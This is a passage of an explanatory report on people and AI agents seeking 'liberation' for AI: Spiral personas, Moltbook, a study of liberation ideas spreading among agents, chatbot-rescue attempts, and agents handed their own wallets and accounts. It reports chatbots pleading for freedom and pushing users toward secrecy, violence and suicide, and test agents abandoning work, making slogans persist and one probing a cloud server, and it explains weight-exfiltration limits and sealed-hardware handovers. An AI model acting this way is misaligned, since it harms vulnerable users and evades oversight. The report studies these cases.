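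Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms the user and gets the user to spread it. An early reader objected that the post offered no data for its claim that most cases were "clearly" parasitic, and the post now presents this only as Lopez's impression. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, observes that parasite language has so far been mostly descriptive, and asks what predictions would follow from it.

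Another reader suggested that the users may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of the motive, and that the AI had also encouraged an inflated sense of the user's importance. Users who enjoy feeling chosen have a further reason to go on believing, whereas those acting only from altruism might stop if they learned that nobody was suffering.

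Spiralists have little organisation that could turn these motives into joint action. They do find each other on Reddit and Discord, and The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* calls them a cult-like community. Lopez rejected the word "cult", according to Gizmodo, because the AI systems weren't acting in a coordinated way. Many of the accounts drew little or no response, according to a report in *The Verge* cited in Brinsa's *A Religion With No Church* (2026).

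The movement has also shrunk. In March 2026 CivAI reported that about half of the accounts Lopez tracked had stopped posting about the Spiral since August 2025. TechRepublic, again relaying *The Verge*, dates a sharp drop to GPT-4o's final retirement in February and says about half of the original accounts were still devoted to the subject. In both reports, the personas depended heavily on GPT-4o, but some users continued without it.

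### What a plea is evidence of

A plea supports the idea that an AI wants to be free only if the AI would be less likely to make it without such a wish. In terms of probability,

odds after the plea = odds before × P(plea | wish) / P(plea | no wish)

A chatbot's plea for freedom is weak evidence that it wants freedom if a chatbot with no wishes would plead almost as often. Suppose, for illustration, that in long, intimate conversations about its own consciousness, a chatbot with no wishes would plead 90 per cent of the time and one with a real wish 95 per cent. Someone who had put the chance of a real wish at 1 per cent should then raise it to only about 1.05 per cent after seeing a plea. Training on human stories and the habit of agreeing with users both make a chatbot with no wishes more likely to plead. Lopez noticed that a few personas were hostile to Spiralism, and that these seemed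 only to mirror their users' views. One of the post's readers compared the personas to chain letters, which have no wishes but spread because people follow the written instructions to copy them.

A chatbot's retraction of its claims to be conscious is weak evidence too. CivAI quotes a user who believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged ChatGPT's claims. When the user confronted ChatGPT, it answered, "We were trying to please you." Lopez points out that this answer was probably another attempt to please. Moore and colleagues recommend training chatbots never to claim sentience, to protect users. If developers do so, the chatbots' denials will be little evidence of whether they are sentient. In a comment on Lopez's post, one defender of AI rights complained that suppressing claims of sentience one by one will make it harder to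 align AI with human interests.

Lopez nevertheless takes the personas somewhat seriously. She reasons that a model gets better at predicting text by representing the text's author in more and more detail, including goals and feelings. At some point the represented author might be saying things for the same sort of reasons a person would. She also points to the word "ache", which many personas use for the pain of losing continuity between chats. Humans don't have this experience, and Lopez knows of no science fiction that describes it, so the personas can't simply be repeating a familiar line.

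But many of these personas came from the same model, so it isn't surprising that they used the same word. Humans also write a great deal about amnesia, dementia and parting, and a model could use that writing to predict what a person in its position might say. CivAI similarly suggests that the AI seems to be predicting how a human in this strange situation would feel. Such prediction would account for the word whether or not the AI feels an ache.

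The remaining argument is Lopez's suggestion that even a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of personhood could be morally equivalent to millions of people, because there are so many chats. At 0.1 per cent, it would take a billion chats to make the equivalent of one million people, and each chat would have to count as a separate individual. Someone who accepts this has a reason to reduce the possible suffering, but releasing the AI is a poor way to do that. If the suffering comes from losing memory, longer memory would help, and a company could provide it without giving up control. Lopez recommends research into this. She also archives personas for users who want to leave them but feel guilty, and has considered running them together in a community if she can fund it.

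### Moltbook and the Church of Molt

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Humans were welcome to observe, according to its front page. Hyde (2026), in *Prophet bots*, reports that within four days it had 1.5 million registered accounts, over 62,000 posts and more than 2.3 million comments. These numbers probably exaggerate its size, because an archive that researchers exported in April contained posts and comments from only 103,408 agents, with about 1.1 million comments.

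An agent called RenBot soon announced a religion, Crustafarianism, for agents "who refuse to die by truncation". A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent loses anything outside that window that it hasn't saved in a file. RenBot compared the window to a lobster's shell. Just as a lobster has to shed its shell to grow, an agent has to discard stale information and keep what is true. The scriptures consist of five tenets, three shells, three rituals and 32 verses, and include advice such as "Praise the bug report". The Church of Molt claims 1,061 adherents on its website.

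Little of this is a request for freedom. Lost memory is a central concern in the religion, as it is for the Spiral personas, but Hyde finds many pillars of best practice in it and no real moral code. An agent could follow most of these pillars by keeping its notes in order, without asking its owner for anything.

Other agents on Moltbook did ask for private channels where they could talk unobserved. Fortune (2026) compared this with an earlier Facebook experiment in which two bots drifted away from English because a private shorthand helped them negotiate, though the Moltbook agents had no such reason. A reader of Lopez's post noticed that one of the requests contained the alchemical symbol for fire, a favourite of the Spiral personas. The ideas may have spread from those personas to Moltbook, a similar model may have produced a similar symbol, or somebody may have told the agent to use it.

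Nobody can tell from a post alone how much of it came from a human. The people who run the agents choose the model and write its instructions, so an owner can easily tell an agent to act like a prophet or a rebel. *MIT Technology Review* called the site "AI theatre", and *Forbes* said humans were controlling the agents. Elon Musk described the site as the "very early stages of the singularity". Even if an agent asked for privacy or freedom unprompted, its owner could still grant the request or switch the agent off.

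### Testing whether a call for AI liberation spreads

If agents can persuade each other, a single believer could spread an idea to many agents by planting it in one. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August 2026 in a project linked to Anthropic. The paper defines a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. One of them carried the idea and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. One message called for the "liberation and dominance" of AI systems over human ones. It spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

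A milder message about AI welfare spread further than the call for dominance. GPT-5.4 agents rejected that call but recorded in memory that machines might need protection against arbitrary erasure. This suggests that agents accept an appeal for care more readily than a call to revolt. The Spiral personas ask for similar protection.

Where the call for liberation did spread, in groups of Gemini 3 Flash agents, some agents stopped their assigned work and wrote manifestos into shared files. They often changed settings so the slogans would reappear later, and discussed converting or "purging" agents that hadn't joined. In one of 20 trials, an agent used a web command, curl, to contact a server belonging to the cloud system it was running on. None of this did harm outside the test.

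In the second experiment, researchers passed ideas along a chain of up to ten meetings between pairs of agents, erasing the conversation after each meeting. If an agent carrying an idea converts each new agent it meets with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when each carrier meets more than 1/p others. For messages telling agents to do something, later carriers succeeded about half the time, so each would have needed to meet more than two others for the message to spread this way. Ideologies were less stable. Some survived the whole chain mostly intact, but in others the call for AI supremacy faded until agents were waiting for humans to give them tasks.

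Agents given a short warning about self-spreading ideas became almost completely immune to them, and some persuaded agents that already held such an idea to drop it. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on social media. On a local copy of Moltbook, the ideas failed to spread by persuasion alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched the real Moltbook and found several attempts to start such an idea, but no sign that any had been very successful.

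The messages in these experiments sounded much like the Spiral personas, with talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance, even when they were about whales or the greatness of one country. The researchers think this is mainly because language models associate such themes with spreading ideas. A persona's mystical tone is therefore poor evidence that it has desires of its own.

### How agents on Moltbook describe humans

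In *How Agents Represent Humans*, also published in August, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) searched the April archive of 1,084,831 Moltbook posts for sentences that might generalise about humans, and had GPT-5.1 classify the sentences they found. Only 14,729 posts, or about 1.4 per cent, contained a candidate sentence, though the search left out sentences that referred only to "people", because on Moltbook the word often means other agents.

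Of the 5,248 sentences that judged humans, about 73 per cent were negative. More than two thirds of the judgements were about competence, typically that humans are slow, inattentive or unable to understand. Another 5,695 sentences described humans without mainly judging them, and most were neutral. Complaints about competence can turn into complaints about control, because an agent that calls human review slow is describing the people who supervise it. One post called human supervision a leash and a security vulnerability, and two commenters agreed.

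A small number of posts went further and described liberation as the domination or replacement of humans. Xu and colleagues found these by searching for hostile language, and don't say what share of all posts they were. They also found that in 11 of the 36 posts that used insults such as "meatbags" and had received comments, a commenter used the same kind of insult. Five of those commenters had never done so before. This may mean that hostility passed from one agent to another, but the study had no control group and didn't examine what the agents' owners had told them to write.

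## People who tried to rescue a chatbot

Most people who believe a chatbot's plea write about it online or save a description of the persona. A few have tried to get the chatbot away from the company that runs it, or to win it rights against that company. The first of these few to become widely known was a man who worked for the company that ran his chatbot.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021, Google software engineer Blake Lemoine began testing whether LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, would produce hate speech. Lemoine was also an ordained priest and called himself a Christian mystic. He later said he had judged LaMDA to be a person on religious rather than scientific grounds.

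When Lemoine asked LaMDA about religion and rights, it replied that it was a person and that being switched off would be like death. It also said that engineers should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Lemoine had invited some of these answers. In the transcript he published, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether that was true, a question to which a model that tends to agree with its users would probably say yes.

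In April 2022 Blake Lemoine sent Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient, and they rejected the claim. He found a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. In June Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. Before losing access to his account, he e-mailed about 200 colleagues and asked them to look after LaMDA while he was away. He also went public that month. The company said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence didn't support them. It dismissed him in July.

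Lemoine argued on LaMDA's behalf, which is the first step on the scale of empowerment, and sought legal protection for it, which points towards the third. He acted under his own name and lost his job. Nobody has reported that he tried to copy the model. People who worry about leaks worry most about a believer inside a laboratory, and Lemoine was one, although it isn't publicly known whether he could have accessed LaMDA's weights.

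### James and the computer in his basement

James, a married father in upstate New York who works in technology, gives journalists only his middle name. He had used ChatGPT since its release, much as people use a search engine. In May 2025 he began discussing the nature and future of AI with it. Gold reports in the CNN article *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that James had already considered whether an AI could be sentient. He was taking a low dose of an antidepressant and says he had no history of psychosis or delusions.

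James became convinced that he had to free ChatGPT because he misunderstood how its memory worked. He thought he had to give it files of their old chats for it to continue them. When it recalled earlier conversations without his help, he was shocked, because he didn't know that OpenAI had expanded its memory. He remembers thinking, "I need to get you out of here."

By June he was trying to "free the digital God from its prison" by moving the chatbot, which he called Eu, onto a computer in his basement. ChatGPT told him what to buy and where, then wrote commands and short programs for him to paste into the machine. He spent $900 according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), and nearly $1,000 according to Gold. He told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, and ChatGPT praised this description as "disarming". He also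 tried to keep the plan secret from OpenAI in case the company shut the chatbot down, but he was making the plan in ChatGPT, so every message about it passed through OpenAI's servers.

James now calls the result "very slightly cool", though it was nothing like the conscious companion he had imagined. He still believed he had to rescue the chatbot that summer, when he read a *New York Times* article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter. ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that he had invented a new kind of mathematics and found a serious security flaw. James recognised his own experience before he finished reading. The episode had lasted nine weeks. He looked for a therapist and joined the Human Line, a support group that Brooks had helped to found. James is now a moderator there. He thinks one of his early conversations with ChatGPT about AI becoming sentient had started it on a role play that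 he mistook for reality.

OpenAI responded to CNN's questions by listing its safeguards, such as referrals to crisis helplines and reminders to take a break. It has acknowledged that these safeguards can become unreliable in long conversations, and James's conversations went on for hours at a time. James is not publicly known to have filed a lawsuit.

Brooks also came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient, but he did not try to rescue it. To attempt a rescue, a person has to believe that the AI is captive as well as conscious, and Brooks believed that their mathematics had unlocked the chatbot's sentience and already let it escape its rules. He instead contacted the American and Canadian authorities about the security flaw.

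### Joseph Ceccanti and SEL

Joseph Ceccanti was one of the earliest users of ChatGPT and at first had no trouble with it. His widow, Kate Fox, is suing OpenAI, and most public information about his beliefs comes from her side of the case. *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, dates the start of his trouble to the arrival of GPT-4o, which they describe as flattering and human-like. They allege that ChatGPT convinced him he had "broken math and physics", and that messages about AI deities followed.

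In the complaint, Fox alleges that ChatGPT led Ceccanti to believe it was a sentient being called SEL, who could control the world if he managed to "free her" from "her box". The Daily Citizen, a publication of the Christian organisation Focus on the Family, quotes the passage. Ceccanti reportedly tried to create an independent AI on a server at home. The lawyers' summary doesn't mention a server, so it is unclear how far he got or whether he thought of the new AI as SEL.

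His exchanges with ChatGPT turned into a mixture of symbols, gibberish and poetry. His wife urged him to stop, and he tried. According to the lawyers, he then suffered withdrawal symptoms and a breakdown in which he did not recognise himself or her. He was involuntarily hospitalised, came home and had another crisis. A behavioural health centre took him in and released him hours later. He died by suicide in August 2025, aged 48.

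The court papers are consistent with these dates. Fox filed her case in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025, one of seven that the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought that day. In a memorandum, the plaintiffs' lawyers date the harm in all of these cases to April 2025 or later and link it to GPT-4o. Fox claims wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and unfair business practices. She also alleges that OpenAI broke California's law against encouraging suicide.

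On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request, which OpenAI had supported, to handle twelve ChatGPT cases together, including Fox's (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order put all twelve on hold until a coordinating judge took over. In March, the state's Judicial Council agreed to coordinate a first batch of ten (Mealey's, *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT*, 2026). Both steps were procedural, and neither determined whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. OpenAI told NPR that the cases are "an incredibly heartbreaking situation".

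### Jonathan Gavalas and the storage site near Miami airport

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. In August 2025 he started using Google's chatbot, Gemini, for shopping, travel plans and help with writing. His marriage was ending. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that police had arrested him in January on a charge of battery against his wife, to which he pleaded not guilty. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Gavalas had no history of mental illness. He isn't known to have held any particular views about AI before that August.

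His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on 4 March 2026. He had found chat logs on his son's computer that filled 2,000 printed pages. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* sets out the alleged sequence. On 12 August the son began using a spoken version of Gemini that responds to the emotion in a user's voice. The next day Google gave the chatbot a lasting memory of past conversations, and two days after that he upgraded to a version costing $250 a month. Gemini then adopted a persona he had not asked for, which he named Xia, and spoke to him as if they were a couple in love.

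The complaint's summary, which the Miami Herald also printed, alleges that Gemini persuaded him it was a fully conscious superintelligence and told him he had been chosen to lead a war to "free" it from digital captivity. He came to believe it was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, according to the Associated Press report *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026).

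In late September Gavalas suddenly quit his job. On 29 September he drove to a storage site near the airport with knives and tactical gear. According to the lawsuit, Gemini had told him that a truck would bring a humanoid robot to serve as its body, and that he should stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. No truck came. Two days later he went back for a medical mannequin that Gemini had described as its body, but the door code it had given him didn't work. Gemini told him the mission was compromised and he should withdraw. The suit alleges that Gemini then presented death as the only way for them to be together, and encouraged him when he said he was afraid. He died by suicide on 2 October.

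Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* offers sympathy to the family and says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Joel Gavalas's son to a crisis hotline many times. Google told *Time* that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play. But Gavalas alleges that when his son asked whether this was a role play, Gemini said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response".

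The logs are so long that both accounts may be accurate. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) draws on transcripts that the *Wall Street Journal* reviewed. Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in fiction, and at times it tried to end the conversation, but the story always resumed. Quoting only the reminders, or only the missions, misrepresents what he read.

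The suit is in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in San Jose, and appears to be the first wrongful-death case over Gemini. Joel Gavalas wants a jury trial and damages. His lawyers argue that the product was defective because it put staying in character above safety, and that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks but nobody restricted it. Google said it was reviewing the claims, which remain unproven.

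### Why the rescues could not work

James, Ceccanti and Gavalas were customers, and customers never receive a commercial model's weights. No command typed at home can fetch them from the company's servers. The chatbot can't send them either, and can only write about moving itself, because an ordinary chat product gives the model no access to the files that contain its weights.

James's commands could therefore install software and, at most, download a model that somebody had already published. OpenAI had not published the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, so whatever ran in his basement was either a different model or a program that passed his messages to OpenAI as before. He could have found out which by disconnecting the machine from the internet and asking it a question, because only a model running in the basement could still answer.

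Size was another obstacle. The memory needed just to hold a model's weights is roughly

gigabytes = parameters (in billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each needs 54 gigabytes. One with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits each. OpenAI has not said how large GPT-4o is, but a computer that cost $1,000 in 2025 could run only a fairly small model at a reasonable speed.

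James could still have moved the text of the old chats to another model, which could have used it to play Eu, though a smaller model would probably have done so less well. Whether this would save anyone depends on what a persona is, but it wouldn't extract anything from OpenAI.

Even a perfect copy of the weights would have been an odd rescue. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the chatbot in OpenAI's data centre would have kept answering other people's questions. The servers run the model on a conversation only when a user sends a message, so nobody was waiting between messages, and they use the same weights for a great many users. If a being suffers in this arrangement, it is hard to say which part of the system a rescuer should take.

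The plan attributed to Gemini had even less to do with the weights. A mannequin has no computer in it, and a humanoid robot would need a connection to Google's servers, or a different model, to speak as Xia. Seizing either would have left the weights under Google's control, so the missions couldn't have freed an AI, though they could have killed people.

Lemoine is the exception, because he worked at the company that held the model's weights. He would have had to get past its access controls and then pay to run a large model somewhere else, but those are practical difficulties. The customers, however skilled, could not have succeeded without breaking into a data centre or recruiting an insider.

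### What stronger home models change

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since James built his machine. In 2026 hobbyists report running a 27-billion-parameter model at home on equipment that costs about US$1,000. Each parameter in their version takes one of only three values, which requires about 1.6 bits, so by the formula above the model needs a little over 5 gigabytes. They say it scores about as well on a general index as Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best commercial models in autumn 2025. If so, for what James spent, he could now run a better model than the one he wanted to rescue.

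It would still not be the same model, but it might continue the character of Eu well enough to persuade him that the move had worked, especially if he gave it all the old conversations. Anyone who tried this in 2025 got a disappointing machine, and so had at least some reason to question the plan, which a good imitation would remove.

The helper's work would also be easier. James pasted in each command by hand, with ChatGPT coaching him at every step. An agent with access to the machine can run the commands itself, so the helper only has to buy the computer, grant permission and leave it switched on. Once the model runs at home, no company can see the conversation, suggest a helpline or close the account, although company oversight did little for Gavalas if his father's account is right.

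On the other hand, a machine at home might satisfy most rescuers. James wanted a companion in his basement that would remember him and that OpenAI couldn't switch off. He could lawfully have that with an open-weight model, but he would then be the agent's new owner, fond of it and able to switch it off himself. To free it in the strict sense, the fifth step on the scale of empowerment, he would have to give up that power, and nothing he has told reporters suggests he was thinking of doing so. An owner might go further if the persona kept pleading after the move and began asking for money or for copies of itself elsewhere. Nobody is known to have done so for a persona they first met in a commercial chatbot.

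All three customers acted between May and October 2025, and no similar attempt begun in 2026 seems to have become public. The Human Line has around 200 members, and NPR's report on it, updated in August 2026, mentions hospitalisations, broken marriages, disappearances and deaths. James is the only person in that report who tried to move a chatbot. The retirement of GPT-4o, the model behind many of the personas of 2025, may explain the lack of newer cases. Some cases may also not have been reported yet, since Gavalas's story came out five months after his death.

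### Secrecy, instructions and ways out

In these cases, other people often knew at least part of what was happening. Lemoine told his employer, a lawyer, Congress and the press. Ceccanti's wife knew enough to urge him to stop. James hid his purpose from his wife, and his friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not what it meant to him. Gavalas once mentioned to his father that Gemini had convinced him AI can be real. His father found this odd but became frightened only when his son left the company and "went dark". By then, the suit alleges, Gemini had told Gavalas that his father was a foreign intelligence asset and that federal agents were watching the house.

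James and Gavalas both relied on the chatbot for instructions, which made it hard for them to find out that their plans were hopeless. James worked in technology and could presumably have learned from a colleague or a manual that ChatGPT's weights weren't available. He asked ChatGPT instead, and it encouraged him. Gemini gave Gavalas real addresses and company names mixed with invented trucks and robots. Edelson thinks the real addresses mattered, because an empty lot might have shown Gavalas that the story was false. When Gavalas sent Gemini a photograph of a car's number plate, it claimed to have run the plate and found that agents had followed him home.

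The truck's absence and the useless door code were good evidence against the story, but they didn't have the effect they would have had on someone with an independent adviser, because the story already explained them. In the complaint, as Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* describes it, the operations seemed to fail because secret government agents were working against the pair. The failures could therefore be taken as evidence that those agents existed.

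None of the four attempts required much money. James spent about as much as a good laptop costs, and Gavalas paid for a subscription. Lemoine made a far larger sacrifice, his career, for the least drastic of the four. How much someone gives up is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the attempt is. James probably spent so little because he didn't know what a real rescue would involve. Someone who did know would have to spend much more and might well go to prison.

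James and Brooks stopped believing their chatbots with help from outside the conversation. James read a newspaper article about a stranger. Brooks put ChatGPT's claims to Gemini, which told him they weren't possible. A second chatbot isn't a dependable remedy, though, because a few months later Gemini allegedly sent Gavalas to the airport. Gemini had reminded Gavalas within their conversation that it was a language model, but this had no lasting effect. Ending the conversations can't be assumed to be a cure either, since Ceccanti's worst crises came after he had tried to stop.

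The cases that reach the public are a skewed sample. We hear about people who recover and talk to journalists, and about people whose families sue after a death. Someone who set up a local model, told it that it was free and quietly went back to work would appear in neither group.

### Delusion or conviction

None of the four is known to have belonged to a successionist or accelerationist movement, or to a church that worships AI. Lemoine came closest to acting from an established faith, a form of Christianity, but he asked for LaMDA to be treated as a person, not as a god or as humanity's successor. James spoke of a "digital God" and Ceccanti's chats came to include talk of AI deities, but in both cases the religious language seems to have developed in conversation with ChatGPT. Gavalas thought of Xia as his wife. The suit mentions superintelligence, but no view about whether AI should succeed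 humanity.

This evidence isn't as strong as it looks. Reporters asked these people and their families about mental health and product safety, and probably not whether they had read Faggella or Verdon. Lawyers who argue that a product caused a delusion also have little reason to mention beliefs their client already held. James's admission that he had already considered AI sentience shows that such beliefs can predate the delusion. But that thought is very common among people interested in AI, and it is very different from a programme for releasing agents.

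If the allegations are accurate, delusion explains the acts of Ceccanti and Gavalas better than conviction does. Each came to believe many false things at once, about physics, spies or himself, and the captive AI was one part of a larger story. Without the delusion, there is no reason to think either man would have wanted to free anything. Lemoine, by contrast, behaved as people with convictions usually do. His belief about LaMDA was probably wrong, but it fitted his religious views, he could defend it in public, and he kept it after his employer and most experts had rejected it.

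James falls between them. He calls his experience an AI-induced delusion, and it ended quickly once he read about someone else's. But his reasoning from the false belief was quite ordinary. He thought a conscious being was in prison, that its captors would shut it down if they learned of the plan, and that he could get it out for less than $1,000. Many people who believed those things would feel, out of common decency, that they ought to help, even if they had no theory of cosmic evolution and no wish for AI to rule.

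A person could reach the same belief without being ill, for instance by accepting an argument that some future model is conscious. They would then have James's motive and a much better understanding of computers. Lemoine's case shows that such a person may go to a lawyer first.

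## Agents given their own money, accounts and servers

People who build their own agents can lawfully give them money, passwords or a server, whereas the customers who tried to rescue a chatbot wanted to take something that belonged to a company. A few builders have done so and described it as setting an AI free. Their projects mainly fit the fourth step on the scale of empowerment, giving an agent money and accounts, though some builders spoke as if they had also taken the fifth, giving up the means to stop it.

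### Truth Terminal and Andreessen's $50,000

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, created the chatbot Truth Terminal in 2024. It grew out of his experiment in letting chatbots talk to each other in endless loops. One conversation, with some goading from Ayrey, produced the scripture of a joke religion about Goatse, an obscene image that internet pranksters have tricked people into viewing since 1999. Ayrey built the bot on an open-weight Llama model and trained it further through conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

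Truth Terminal first posted on X in June 2024. That summer Marc Andreessen, who had written in his manifesto that all the machines work for us, gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. He called this a "no-strings attached grant", according to QOSHE's *The AI bot that became a real-life millionaire* (2025), a BBC article. In October traders responded to the bot's posts by creating a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, called Goatseus Maximus or GOAT. The bot's share of the tokens was soon worth over $1 million. One memecoin inspired by its posts reached a total value of more than $1 billion before settling at around $80 million. Nearly all of Truth Terminal's known wealth therefore came from gifts and speculation rather than from selling work.

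The money belongs to the bot only in a loose sense, because Ayrey manages the wallet. In a statement carried in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he has said he will transfer it to a trust or a similar legal entity, and will leave the bot's holdings alone until there is a transparent way to make decisions about them. He later sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, privately. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that the buyer had to agree to hold the tokens responsibly. A human arranged the sale and set its terms, even if Ayrey consulted the bot first.

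Ayrey also decides what the model posts. A program he wrote lets it open applications, browse the web and read its social media feed, but not post on its own. The model drafts possible replies and Ayrey picks one, or asks for more if it seems about to post something terrible, such as a call to riot. He says he tries to choose the reply that best represents the AI's intent. He told the BBC that letting it post by itself would be easy but "irresponsible".

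This makes the posts poor evidence of what the model would say on its own. Suppose one draft in ten sounds like a being that longs for freedom. If Ayrey sees ten drafts, there is about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of them sounds that way. By choosing those drafts, he could make the account sound much more rebellious than the model usually does, even if he wrote none of the posts himself.

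Ayrey acted out of affection, curiosity and caution. He told Agnew that the model's humour had persuaded him to "take actions on its behalf". When he first ran it, it wrote that it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad that he turned it off after playing with it. He says he had a bit of an existential crisis over how easy such a thing had become to build. He calls these systems "really good simulations of people" and sees a deep risk in believing they have souls. He also complained that many people were making a lot of money from the output of what he described as basically a baby. He chose to look after the bot in response to its messages, and he is now setting up a foundation to protect its autonomy until governments grant AIs legal rights.

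### TEE_HEE and the password its makers couldn't read

Some engineers thought Truth Terminal wasn't free enough. It might have "a very freedom-loving parent", as the AI company Nous Research put it, but nobody could check whether Ayrey was writing its posts himself. In October 2024 Nous Research and members of two other teams, Teleport and Flashbots, released TEE_HEE, a bot with an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet that its makers could not get into.

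The name comes from the trusted execution environment, or TEE, a sealed-off area of a computer's processor. A program running inside it can read its own memory, but the machine's owner can't, even with administrator privileges. The chip can also sign a statement containing a fingerprint of the program's code. Anyone can download the published code, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the signed one. If the fingerprints match, the sealed area is running the published code, without a hidden extra line that sends passwords to the program's makers.

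The handover then went as follows.

1. The makers gave the sealed program the password to an e-mail account that had no recovery options. The program invented a new password and changed it.
2. The program logged in to the X account and changed that password too. It linked the account to its own e-mail address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions.
3. The chip signed a statement that included the name of the X account, so that outsiders could verify the handover.
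4. The program obtained permission to post through X's interface for software, and began posting every 30 minutes.

Without the first two steps, the makers could have clicked "forgot password" and taken the account back. The wallet was simpler because the program only had to generate the secret key inside the sealed area and keep it there. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes this sort of key ownership as the basis of "self-sovereignty" for agents.

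The makers kept some control over the program. After seven days it printed the account's passwords in a log they could read, so that they could recover the account or pass it on to another AI. They could also shut down the single machine it ran on. The language model ran elsewhere and was reached through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, which the makers had to trust to return the answers faithfully. Researchers have since published attacks on the kind of hardware the program ran on, and Flashbots has told its users about them.

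For a week, the makers gave up the power to direct the bot but kept the power to stop it. A sealed program can have sole control of its accounts and still depend on somebody to leave its machine running. Freeing the bot would also have required a way for it to move to other machines and money to rent them.

The makers announced the bot at 4.11 pm Pacific time on 29 October, and by 4.45 somebody had created a memecoin named $TEE, according to the timeline in Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. Its nominal value passed $40 million within six hours (ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme*). The makers wrote in capital letters that they had no affiliation with any token. Phala, which supplied some of the software, agreed and added that the chip's signed statements make this easy to verify. The statements can show that the sealed program didn't issue the token, but they can't verify the makers'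 claim because they don't cover what people do with their own wallets. Still, there is no sign that the makers were involved.

Nous Research called TEE_HEE a "social experiment". Most of the announcement is about proving that no human was writing the posts, and they compared a bot without such proof to a puppet. They also wanted a better spectacle, and compared watching an AI with a human minder to watching a tightrope walker on a safety rope. Near the end they use the language of liberation, but directly after a joke about a pet rock named Ralph. They urge readers to set their pet rocks free "as demanded by the AI themselves", and describe AIs as genuine subjects with a right to refuse requests.

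### Automaton, which had to pay or stop

In February 2026 Conway Research released Automaton, free software for running agents that pay their own costs. In its description of the project, Conway Research complains that the most intelligent system ever built can't buy a $5 server. It adds that "we have built minds that can think for themselves" but haven't let them act for themselves.

When someone starts an Automaton, the software creates a wallet, gets access to Conway's servers and begins following an opening instruction from its human creator. Its balance then determines what it can do. With plenty of money, it uses one of the best commercial models. As funds fall, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. At a critical level it looks for "any path to revenue", and at zero it stops. An Automaton can rewrite its own code and keeps a file called SOUL.md about who it is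 becoming. If it does well, it can start a "child" with its own wallet and instructions.

Three fixed laws restrict the agent. It must never harm a human, even to survive. It must earn its living by honest work, without spam or scams. It must not deceive anyone, though it need not obey strangers. The software prevents an agent from changing these laws, but the licence allows anyone to alter the code, so a person could remove the laws before starting an agent.

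People keep a good deal of control over an Automaton, although it is described as needing no human operator. The creator writes the opening instruction, may inspect every change the agent makes to itself, and can top up its balance with a single command. Conway owns the servers and sells access to the models, so it could presumably cut off an agent regardless of the agent's balance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that the real benefit of a wallet is automation, meaning that an agent can make payments without waiting for a human's approval. The arrangement also benefits Conway, because agents must keep buying computing from some provider to stay running.

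BestHub's *Automaton* reports that more than 18,000 agents registered within a few days of the launch. Registering puts an agent on a public list, but doesn't show that the agent ran for long, or at all. Nobody seems to have published how many agents were running or how much they earned, and no Automaton is publicly known to have kept running after its creator stopped supporting it.

*Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), an article signed by the agent itself, gives the fullest account of a single agent. The agent, Fortune Cat, had run on Conway's servers for more than 230 hours and had $7.61 left. It had started 371 child agents, about one every 37 minutes, and all of them had stopped. Fortune Cat used them as workers on tasks of four hours at most, whereas Conway describes independent descendants. The article lists four "revenue models that actually work" but reports no income from any of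 them, and it ends by asking readers for tips. A human may have written much of it, but someone promoting the software would be unlikely to invent such a poor result.

### How other agents tried to earn

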